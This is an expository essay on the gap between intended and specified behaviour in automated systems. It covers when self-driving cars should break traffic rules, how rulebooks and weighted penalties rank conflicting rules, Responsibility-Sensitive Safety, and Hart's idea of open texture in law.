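Schauer's rules are addressed to people, who bring a good deal of unwritten understanding to them. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem in engineering, which they call the *semantic gap*. It is the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification that engineers build from. The intentions are implicit, often ambiguous, and more varied than the specification. The gap therefore includes both rules that give the wrong result and rules that nobody thought to write.

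Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three root causes:

- **The surroundings are complex and unpredictable.** A city street contains road users of many shapes, speeds and abilities, and it will change as people adapt to driverless cars. No specification can describe it completely.
- **The system is complex and unpredictable too.** Its sensors and algorithms are complicated in themselves, it may change with experience, and its incomplete grasp of its surroundings limits how it can react.
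- **People hand over more of the decisions.** Tasks that used to rely on human interpretation, ethical judgement and respect for the law now have to appear in the specification. A Level 4 car has no driver to take over, so its specification must say what to do even when no completely safe option remains.

With machine learning, engineers can train a network on examples instead of writing out the behaviour. Burton and colleagues argue that this shifts the difficulty from specifying the behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. As an illustration, they imagine a network that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83 per cent in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

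The argument still holds for better networks, which flicker less. To show that a car stops whenever people would want it to, a tester needs a specification of when that is, which training was supposed to make unnecessary. Tesla's European tests at traffic lights avoided the need for one by counting a pass whenever the safety driver did not intervene, so they relied on the driver's judgement instead.

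In practice, developers narrow the gap mostly by giving up some of the intended behaviour so that the rest is easier to specify. They restrict the system's operating conditions, limit what the learned components can affect, or have the car pull over when a situation is unclear.

### A system that advises on sepsis

Burton and colleagues' example outside driving is AI Clinician, which advises intensive-care staff on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how to balance the two. Traditional practice favours fluid, but there is some evidence that large volumes increase mortality.

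The system works in four-hour steps. At each step, it uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels, including zero, for each treatment. Its developers trained it on past patients' records using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores. It ignores how the patient reached their present state.

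The clinicians aim to cure the patient, but the system's specification is to choose doses that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states. The two can diverge when something important is missing from the record. For instance, some changes in a patient's fluid balance are never recorded electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much already. It would then be following its specification but failing the clinicians' aim, like the car that enters on green into a jaywalker's path.

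It is also hard to show that the advice is good. The most direct test would be to follow it for some patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients given standard care, but bad advice could injure them. By 2019, researchers had instead used past records to estimate how the recommendations would have compared with clinicians' decisions. To do this, they had to model clinicians as if they, like the system, considered only a patient's recorded present state, although clinicians also use the patient's history and a physical examination. The test therefore left out some of the same information as the system did, so it could easily miss errors caused by that omission.

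A clinician has the final say and should catch such errors, but one who is too busy to question the system's advice no longer provides a check. Clinicians could work out each treatment independently, but they would then gain little from the system.

### The argument for breaking traffic rules

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that automated vehicles should sometimes break traffic rules to reduce the risk of harm. They build on a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommended considering when this might be allowed. Their argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

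1. Traffic rules exist largely for safety, and their authors assumed human drivers who would use some discretion.
2. In some situations, breaking a rule carries less risk of harm than following it.
3. Nobody can list all of these situations in advance, so adding exceptions to the rules will not be enough.
4. A vehicle can compare the risks of complying and not complying as a situation arises.
5. Governments can decide, after public consultation, how vehicles should weigh those risks.
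6. Therefore, a vehicle should break a rule when a comparison weighted in this way favours doing so.

The law supports the first two premises. In Britain it is normally an offence to drive on the pavement, but a driver who does so to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency has a defence. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law for the government, held a consultation that asked whether automated vehicles should also be able to mount the kerb. The consultation had 178 respondents, and Reed and colleagues examined the published responses. Most thought avoiding a collision could justify mounting the kerb as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although the Highway Code tells human drivers not to do this. About a third would allow it to keep traffic moving.

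Respondents disagreed more about speeding. Some would let a car briefly exceed the limit to finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. Others said that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that might require speeding, and that any tolerance would become the new limit.

The second premise weakens as the danger becomes less immediate. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to get to. Several experts said the car should overtake, because staying behind would hold up traffic, unsettle the cyclist and perhaps provoke riskier behaviour from others. Only one expert, the specialist in law, said it should stay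 behind. The interviews show that informed people find the rule too strict here, but they don't establish that overtaking is safer, because nobody measured the risks. The experts also disagreed about whether overtaking would be illegal, since one pointed out that British law allows drivers to pass very slow cyclists.

Reed and colleagues take the disagreement among respondents as evidence for the third premise. They argue that if people can't agree on rules for speeding and mounting kerbs, more rules will not settle the matter, and that governments should define an "ethical goal function" that specifies what vehicles should value. But this function would have to settle the same disagreements numerically. Someone who thinks that a car should never mount the kerb is unlikely to accept a formula that sometimes makes it do so.

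### Can the car recognise an exception?

The fourth premise requires a car to distinguish real exceptions from situations that merely resemble them. This is harder when real exceptions are rare. Suppose that running a red light is justified once in every 100,000 red lights, and that a detector finds 99 per cent of these cases but also raises a false alarm at one in every 1,000 of the others. Over 100,000 red lights, it will find about one real exception and raise about 100 false alarms. A car that acts on every alarm does good overall only if

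harm avoided by one justified crossing > 100 × expected harm of one unjustified crossing

If false alarms occurred only once in a million red lights, there would be about ten real exceptions for each false alarm, and acting on the alarm would probably be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show that a detector can find nearly every exception and still make the car more dangerous. Schauer's comparison of six mistakes with ten works the same way.

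Some exceptions are easier to recognise than others. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car is already measuring the distance and predicting the pedestrian's path. To make way for an ambulance at a red light, the car has to recognise the ambulance, work out that it is blocking the ambulance's path, find a space to move into and check that cross traffic has stopped.

A self-driving car can fail to make way for an emergency vehicle even when no red light is involved. In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Waymo confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, and that officials said it had not significantly hindered the emergency response.

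Reed and colleagues doubted in 2021 that deep learning could handle unusual situations, because no set of training examples covers them all. Developers now have better tools, such as the vision-language model that Waymo uses for rare scenes. But they still have to measure how often such a model wrongly detects an emergency, and measuring a rate of one in a million takes a great deal of driving or a very realistic simulator.

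### Will other road users expect it?

Other people plan their movements around what they expect a car to do. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that if people expect automated vehicles to always stop at red lights, one that doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for others. People seem to expect automated vehicles to follow rules even away from roads. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian and Azad (2025) surveyed 116 people about a self-driving golf cart moving among pedestrians and found that they expected it to follow common traffic rules.

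Strict obedience can also surprise other drivers. Burton and colleagues describe a car that stops behind an obstacle because it refuses to cross a solid line, and risks being hit by a driver who expected it to go round. McLachlan and colleagues similarly suggest that automated vehicles may need a capacity for "strategic rule breaking" to coexist with human drivers. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Noah Goodall, in which other vehicles were 4.8 times more likely to hit an automated vehicle from behind than a human-driven one. Goodall thought that the way automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. That figure describes the vehicles of several years ago, and it doesn't show that breaking rules would have helped, because a car can stop lawfully and still brake early and smoothly enough for the driver behind.

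Predictability matters more for some rules than for others. Drivers with a green light rely on cross traffic to stop and may barely look, so an unexpected crossing on red is dangerous even when there is a good reason for it. A car that crosses a solid line on an empty road with a clear view has no other drivers to surprise.

### Who answers for a mistake?

When a human driver breaks a rule for what seems a good reason, police and courts can judge the decision afterwards. An automated vehicle's developer makes much of that decision in advance, for every car that runs the software. The cars also record their speed and position, so they leave evidence of breaches that would go unnoticed with a human driver. Reed and colleagues ask whether authorities should prosecute every minor breach. For some offences, such as speeding in Britain, the driver's intention is irrelevant, so a good reason may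 not prevent a conviction.

Moral blame is also hard to assign. Burton and colleagues hold that people deserve blame only for what they could control and could reasonably have understood, although negligent ignorance is no excuse. A developer may not have foreseen how a learned system would behave at a particular junction. They describe a related weakness in English compensation law. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligent driving, but software isn't a legal person and can't be negligent. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the injured person may therefore have to prove that the product was defective or that a company was at fault.

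Records could help investigators. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes systems that log an illegal manoeuvre as permissible under an emergency exception. Such an entry shows how the car classified the situation, but that classification may itself be disputed. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a different paper from Burton and colleagues' article with the same main title, describes a simulation in which vehicles can break Highway Code rules. The program then checks whether anyone detected the violation, accounts for mitigating circumstances and imposes a penalty.

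Schauer discusses two ways to penalise people who break rules with good intentions. One is to punish every breach, including those that turned out for the best, but people find it hard to punish someone who was right. The other is to punish only the breaches that turned out badly, but severely, so that people break a rule only when they are very sure. The second approach would encourage developers to test exceptions carefully, though a cautious company might respond by programming none.

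### The case for strict compliance

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that automated vehicles should obey every clear traffic rule except when a collision is imminent. They accept that human drivers routinely break rules to save time, but argue that the law offers no clear defence for doing so and that a company shouldn't choose which laws its cars follow. If a rule obstructs traffic without improving safety, they think the developer should ask regulators to change it, which gives the public a say.

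Compliance also gives lawmakers more control. If a city lowers a speed limit, human drivers may ignore the change, but strictly compliant cars will all slow down. This applies Schauer's argument about authority to fleets of vehicles. It counters the first premise of the case for rule-breaking, because assuming that human drivers will use discretion does not automatically give a software company the same discretion.

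Strict compliance in this sense still allows some flexibility, because many supposed violations are lawful. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and the state's highest criminal court has said that swerving prudently around a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence. D'Amato and colleagues would let the car use judgement where a rule leaves room for it. For example, if the law allows cars to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

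Their exception for imminent collisions comes from the legal defence of necessity, which excuses an offence that prevents a greater harm. A car may break a traffic rule only if all four of these conditions hold:

- breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe;
- the car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules;
- the car predicts that obeying would cause greater harm;
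- the manoeuvre does not breach the car's duty of care to anyone else.

To apply these conditions, the planner maintains two boundaries around the car. The outer one marks the minimum distance the car must keep from other road users, and the inner one marks where a collision would occur, plus a small margin for sensor error. A collision counts as imminent when the planner predicts that something will cross the inner boundary. The planner typically plans about ten seconds ahead, and by the end of the planned path the car must be obeying the rules again or have reached a safe state.

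Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger someone who was not involved. Under this rule, software doesn't have to decide whose life is worth more, but the outcome is sometimes worse than if the car minimised total harm.

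The approach has other drawbacks. D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may slow traffic. The car behind the cyclist would have to stay there unless the local law let it pass, and drivers stuck behind it might take risks. Changing a rule through regulators also takes time.

The exception is also narrower than the legal defence that inspired it. Florida's necessity defence covers imminent harm to a third person, which could include a patient in an ambulance, but the rule proposed for vehicles requires an imminent collision. A car at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it isn't about to collide with anything, so it must stay where it is unless the traffic code allows it to move. Legislators could add a permission for that case, and engineers could then build and test a detector for it alone. Reed and colleagues would reply that legislators will always miss some cases.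 That is surely true, but it justifies wider discretion only if the missed cases do more harm than the false alarms that discretion would cause, and neither paper estimates how often either would occur.

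## Ranking rules that conflict, and stating the aim directly

An exception for imminent collisions settles one kind of conflict between rules, but cars face many others. A delivery van may block the lane where the centre line is solid, or a car may be able to stop for a yellow light only by braking harder than its comfort rule allows. Developers can't write an exception for every conflict, so they also use two more general methods. They rank the rules to determine which one the car breaks first, or they write part of the aim into the software as a separate rule.

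### Rulebooks

Much recent work on ranking rules builds on the *rulebook*. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced this format for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook compares whole drives, including the movements of the car and everyone around it.

A *rule* in this format is a function *r*, called a violation metric, that gives each drive *x* a score *r*(*x*), again with zero for full compliance. The choice of metric determines what the car does when it can't comply. If a speed-limit rule scores only 0 or 1, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies,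 so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid hitting someone. They don't forbid any drive outright, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one.

A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with an order of priority that may leave some pairs unranked. The order of the rules produces an order of drives:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less than *y* does.

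Suppose a car comes round a bend and finds a broken-down van partly blocking its lane, too close to stop. It has three possible paths, with these (invented) scores:

| Path | Collision: impact speed in m/s | Clearance: metres short of the required 1 m | Double line: metres over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Swing out across the line | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

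Suppose the collision rule ranks highest, then the clearance rule, then the double-line rule. Swinging out across the line ranks above braking because it breaks the collision rule less, even though it breaks the double-line rule more. It also ranks above squeezing past, because it breaks the clearance rule less, and that rule outranks the double-line rule. The car therefore swings out.

If the designer swaps clearance and the double line, the best path is to squeeze past the van without leaving the lane. Censi and colleagues tried both orders in nuTonomy's planner, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and the planned path changed in the same way. Ranking the double line above collision would be worse, because if the van blocked the whole lane, the car would hit it rather than cross the line.

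### Unranked pairs and new rules

A designer can also leave the clearance and double-line rules unranked relative to each other. If the collision rule is still at the top, both ways round the van rank above braking. Neither ranks above the other, because the collision rule scores them the same, squeezing past is worse on clearance, and swinging out is worse on the line.

Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose. They think national or global regulation should set the priorities involving safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers can settle the rest. Designers may combine the scores of equally ranked rules in a weighted sum, but they have no agreed way to trade one rule against another when the pair is unranked.

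The car still has to pick a path, so developers add priorities until every comparison has an answer. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires any two rules to be ranked one above the other or treated as equal. Its controller looks for a path that satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, it relaxes rules, starting with the lowest-ranked.

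They also used the ranking to judge drives afterwards. A drive fails if their software can find another that breaks the ranked rules less. A drive that crosses a lane line to avoid a pedestrian can therefore pass, even though a check of the lane rule alone would record a violation. However, a poor drive also passes if the software fails to find a better one.

The right order of the rules may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may matter more than keeping to the correct side of the road.

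Adding a rule to a finished ranking can undo decisions that people have already made. Suppose an engineer adds a comfort rule against sharp sideways movement:

- At the top of the ranking, it makes braking into the van better than swerving round it.
- If the engineer leaves it unranked, swerving no longer beats braking, because swerving breaks the new rule more and no rule ranks above it to settle the matter.
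- At the bottom, it decides only between drives that all the older rules score identically.

Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking preserves every existing preference between drives. Ranking a previously unranked pair of rules also preserves these preferences, as does combining equally ranked rules into one score. The guarantee is of little use for an important new rule. A duty to stop for school buses belongs far above comfort, so whoever adds it has to check again how it affects decisions that depend on the rules below it.

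This checking grows quickly with the number of rules. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. The researchers proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups. Twelve groups make only 66 pairs, although the rules within each group still need to be arranged.

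### Ranking compared with weighting

Weighted penalties are the usual alternative to ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes both as special cases of a rulebook. Weighting puts all the rules at one rank, while strict ranking gives every rule its own rank. Mathematicians call strict ranking *lexicographic* because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match.

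Consider a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with this cost:

100 × (1 if the car passes too closely) + 10 × (number of hard brakings) + 1 × (seconds of delay)

Staying behind the cyclist would mean three hard brakings and 80 seconds of delay, for a total penalty of 30 + 80 = 110. Squeezing past immediately has a penalty of 100, so the weighted planner squeezes past. A planner with a strict ranking compares only the first term, which is 1 for passing and 0 for waiting, so it waits. Raising the first weight to 1,000 protects the cyclist here, but enough minor benefits could still outweigh it.

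Even so, developers often use weights, because strict ranking takes more computation. With four tiers of rules, a planner has to solve five optimisation problems in a row. It solves one for each tier, without making the tiers above it any worse, and then one for the remaining objectives. It may have to do this between 10 and 100 times a second. With weights, it solves only one problem each time.

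*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner of this kind from the truck developer Torc Robotics. (MPC, or model predictive control, means planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again.) The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with penalty weights from 1 to 100 million. The researchers state that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

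In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded driving. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower on speed limits and 2.1 points lower on staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the hardest scenes. The planner has no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the scoring system, including the one for stop signs. It scored well on some of these only because the situations they cover rarely came up.

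Even a simple penalty needs careful design. The planner's traffic-light penalty multiplies the car's speed by a factor that grows as the car nears the light. Without a lower limit of zero, that factor would be negative far from the light, and the penalty would become a reward for accelerating towards it.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its weight. Suppose that each metre over a line saves the car *k* units of other costs, that the car goes *s* metres over, and that the weight is *w*:

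linear penalty: total change in cost = *ws* − *ks*

squared penalty: total change in cost = *ws*² − *ks*

The linear penalty keeps the car behind the line whenever *w* is greater than *k*, but with the squared penalty the optimal choice is always to cross the line by *k*/(2*w*) metres. If *k* is 20 and *w* is 100, the car crosses by 10 centimetres. A larger weight reduces this distance but never to zero. The Torc planner uses squared penalties because they made its optimisation software much more reliable.

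*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out when weights give exactly the same path as a ranking, for a simplified class of planning problems. With linear penalties, suitable weights can exist, and they need not be far apart. In nine of eleven types of scene, the calculated weights were close to equal, whereas the usual rule of thumb was 100 to 10 to 1. But the weights needed change as the traffic moves. No single set stayed valid throughout a simulated drive, and a typical set was no longer valid the next time the researchers checked. They propose using weights most of the time and switching to the full ranking when a monitor detects a problem, although their monitor caught only some of the lapses.

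Besides taking computing time, strict ranking ignores how large the differences between scores are. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares a drive that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next with one that scores 3.006 and 2. Strict ranking prefers the first drive because its top-rule score is 0.001 lower, even though that difference could easily be measurement error and the second drive scores 98 lower on the next rule.

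Their remedy is to sort violations into coarse steps. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same step, and exceeding it by 10 as a higher one. Coarse steps also make it possible to turn the ranking into a single number. For a car behind a broken-down vehicle, they rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The total is

32 × collision step + 4 × progress step + lane step

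The collision step is at most 1, the progress step at most 6 and the lane step at most 3. The worst lane violation adds 3, less than a single step of progress, and the worst progress and lane scores together add 27, less than a collision. Although these are weights, every score has a maximum, so no number of minor benefits can overturn the ranking. The best of five sample paths leaves the lane briefly and returns, for a total of 5. A path that stays in the lane but makes little progress gets 20, and one that ends in a collision gets 48.

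The steps can reverse some choices, because the lane rule decides between two paths in the same progress step even though an exact ranking would have preferred the one that got slightly further. Finer steps reduced this error in 10,000 randomly generated test problems. Halder and colleagues also recommend that a remote operator or an automatic checker approve any manoeuvre that breaks a rule on purpose. Without approval, they recommend that the car use a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

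Uncertainty makes the lack of proportion worse, because every real path has some chance of a collision. If the top rule is scored by that chance, the smallest reduction outranks everything else, and a car might wait an hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the format to drives with uncertain outcomes. Another solution is to define how much care is enough, so that many paths score exactly zero on the top rule and the lower rules can be used to choose among them.

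### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a definition at Mobileye, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They began by rejecting the most obvious statement of the aim, that the car must never be in an accident. A car with traffic on all sides on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. They turned instead to the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others, and reduced it to five rules:

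- Don't hit another car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

Mobileye's *RSS Explained* contrasts these implicit rules with explicit ones such as speed limits and stop signs, which it calls easy for a machine to follow. (The trouble that researchers have had in formalising yellow lights suggests that explicit rules are not all easy either.)

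To turn the first of the five into mathematics, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask how large a gap the rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case they allow for, the rear car speeds up until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The required gap is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are:

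- *v* and *u*, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- *t*, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, the most that the rear car accelerates during that time;
- *b*, the least that it brakes afterwards;
- *B*, the hardest braking that it assumes of the front car.

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

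rear car before it brakes: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

rear car while braking from 21 m/s: 21²/(2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 metres

front car while braking from 20 m/s: 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres

required gap: 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

At this speed, the required gap of 40.4 metres is about two seconds of driving. Engineers can also use it to measure the size of a violation, since a car that follows at 30 metres is 10.4 metres short.

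RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap falls below *d*. The rear car must then make a "proper response", which means accelerating by no more than *a* during the response time and then braking by at least *b* until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than *B* or reverses. The proof works because the gap must shrink to *d* before any collision, and *d* is defined as just enough room for the proper response to work. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this result, checked with theorem-proving software, for cars travelling one behind the other.

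RSS doesn't need to rank its rules, because its designers chose them so that they wouldn't conflict. The car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front.

RSS can still conflict with ordinary traffic rules, and when it does, it takes priority. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* ranks avoiding a crash above following the rules on lane lines, provided the manoeuvre causes no other crash.

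### What the formula covers

The original aim was to avoid accidents. RSS only keeps a vehicle from causing them, and only if its assumptions about other road users hold. If every vehicle followed RSS and those assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

Traffic codes don't usually make this much explicit. For instance, RSS treats a green light as priority over other traffic, not as permission to go. If a car that entered on red is stuck in the junction, a car with a green light and enough room must brake for it.

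RSS doesn't cover collisions caused by someone else's mistake, except that the car must evade them if possible. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red signal while a car approaches on green. The car may keep to its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has its safe distance, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. A cautious human driver might have slowed down on seeing a child at the kerb, but RSS doesn't require that here.

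Avoiding blame can conflict with reducing harm. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them in the car's lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues write that this ranking fully captures the idea of RSS. It captures the priority given to fault, but a planner also needs a test for whose fault a collision would be, which the RSS distances and responses provide.

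The proof's assumptions matter just as much. If the front car in the worked example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner. A rear car that left exactly the required gap and then did only the minimum would hit it at about 6 m/s. The proof doesn't cover a front car that runs into stationary traffic, because the car then stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

### Choosing the numbers

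Small changes to the assumptions move the required gap a long way:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| The response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Both cars brake half as hard, as they might on snow | 70.5 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that assuming the front car can brake extremely hard makes the guarantee hold in more cases but produces a car so defensive that it obstructs traffic. The formula makes this trade-off between safety and traffic flow explicit but does not settle it. They argued that regulators should set its values, perhaps with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads.

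Much of the later criticism concerns these values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews studies that calibrated RSS on recorded driving, and reports that values matching average human behaviour may be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, instead infers their acceleration and braking limits from their recent motion. This should make a car less overcautious. But ten seconds of gentle braking is little evidence of how hard a driver would brake in an emergency, which is what the formula requires.

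The response time can change too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. If the connection added half a second, the car in the example would need another 16 metres.

Other researchers have dropped or loosened parts of RSS. Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used the RSS distance to define "danger" when they formalised the 24 motorway scenarios in an international standard for safety tests. They left out responsibility, and chose the distance partly because it left them few other thresholds to tune. *ScenePilot* (2026), a program that generates test scenes a car could only just survive, replaces the RSS distances with looser ones based on physical limits, because the RSS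 distances are deliberately too conservative to pick out such scenes.

RSS's account of responsibility is also open to dispute. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from its proper response. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic that can express permissions as well as obligations, with a duty to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. Where assertive driving becomes aggressive depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS sets that boundary with numbers, but a court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care doesn't have to use the same numbers.

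## Why obeying the law is more than following a list of rules

People who expect a driverless car to obey the law expect it to follow the whole traffic code and to take reasonable care, a legal duty whose requirements are decided by courts. Engineers can program a list of provisions, such as the 57 that Sun and colleagues formalised from China's traffic regulations. But a car can follow every provision on such a list and still break a provision that changed last week or applies only in the next town.

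The difference can be written as two conditions:

following a list: for every rule *r* on the list, the car complies with *r*

obeying the law: for every provision *r* in force at this place and time, the car complies with *r*

The list of rules stays as the engineers wrote it, but the law that applies depends on where and when the car is driving. Obeying the law therefore remains an implicit goal, no matter how long the list gets.

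There is a short argument that nobody can fully verify that a car will meet this goal:

1. Verifying that a system has a property requires a complete specification of that property.
2. Traffic law does not supply a complete specification of legal driving.
3. Whether a provision applies depends on facts that the car can only estimate.
4. Police and courts make the final judgement, after the event.
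5. Therefore, nobody can fully verify in advance that a car will obey the law.

The conclusion already follows from the first two statements. The other two would still cause trouble even if lawmakers made the code perfectly precise, because the car could misjudge the facts and a court could disagree with the engineers about how the code applied to those facts.

### Staying well inside the law

Verification covers only the situations in the specification. A program that checks only the red-light formula can't determine whether a car passed a cyclist lawfully.

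But a developer may not need to know exactly which driving is legal. If a law requires a "safe distance" and every court would accept a gap of four seconds, engineers can verify that the car always leaves at least four seconds. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, argues in a 2017 study of Dutch traffic law that designers need a policy that ensures compliance with a vague term, not the term's full meaning.

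Holding a system to a stricter standard than the law works well when the law sets a limit in only one direction, but it often sets limits in both. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids drivers to endanger others and also forbids them to impede traffic. California has a similar rule against driving slowly enough to block normal traffic. In 2015, police there stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. A stricter standard helps only if someone can show that meeting it always means obeying the law, which is easy for a speed limit but hard for a duty to take care.

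### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard explanation of why laws leave questions open. In a 1958 article, he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the "core" and the doubtful ones the "penumbra". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of general words "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

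Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the penumbra. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When a child brings an electric toy car to the park, someone has to choose between quiet and the child's enjoyment, which the lawmakers never did. In the penumbra the rule gives no clear answer, unlike Schauer's over-inclusive rules, which give a clear answer that happens to be wrong.

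Lon Fuller, Hart's main critic, doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would forbid citizens to mount a working army truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. If Fuller is right, a reader needs to know a rule's purpose to apply even its plainest words, and a self-driving car programmed with only the words will sometimes misapply them. Hart's view leaves engineers a large core of cases that they can encode.

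Traffic law has penumbras too. In Britain it is an offence to drive "without due care and attention", which means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Passing parked cars at 28 mph in a 30 mph zone may be careful at five in the morning, but it probably isn't outside a school at half past three when a ball rolls out between two of the cars. Hart used "due care" as an example of a standard that lawmakers leave open on purpose because the situations it covers vary too much for fixed rules.

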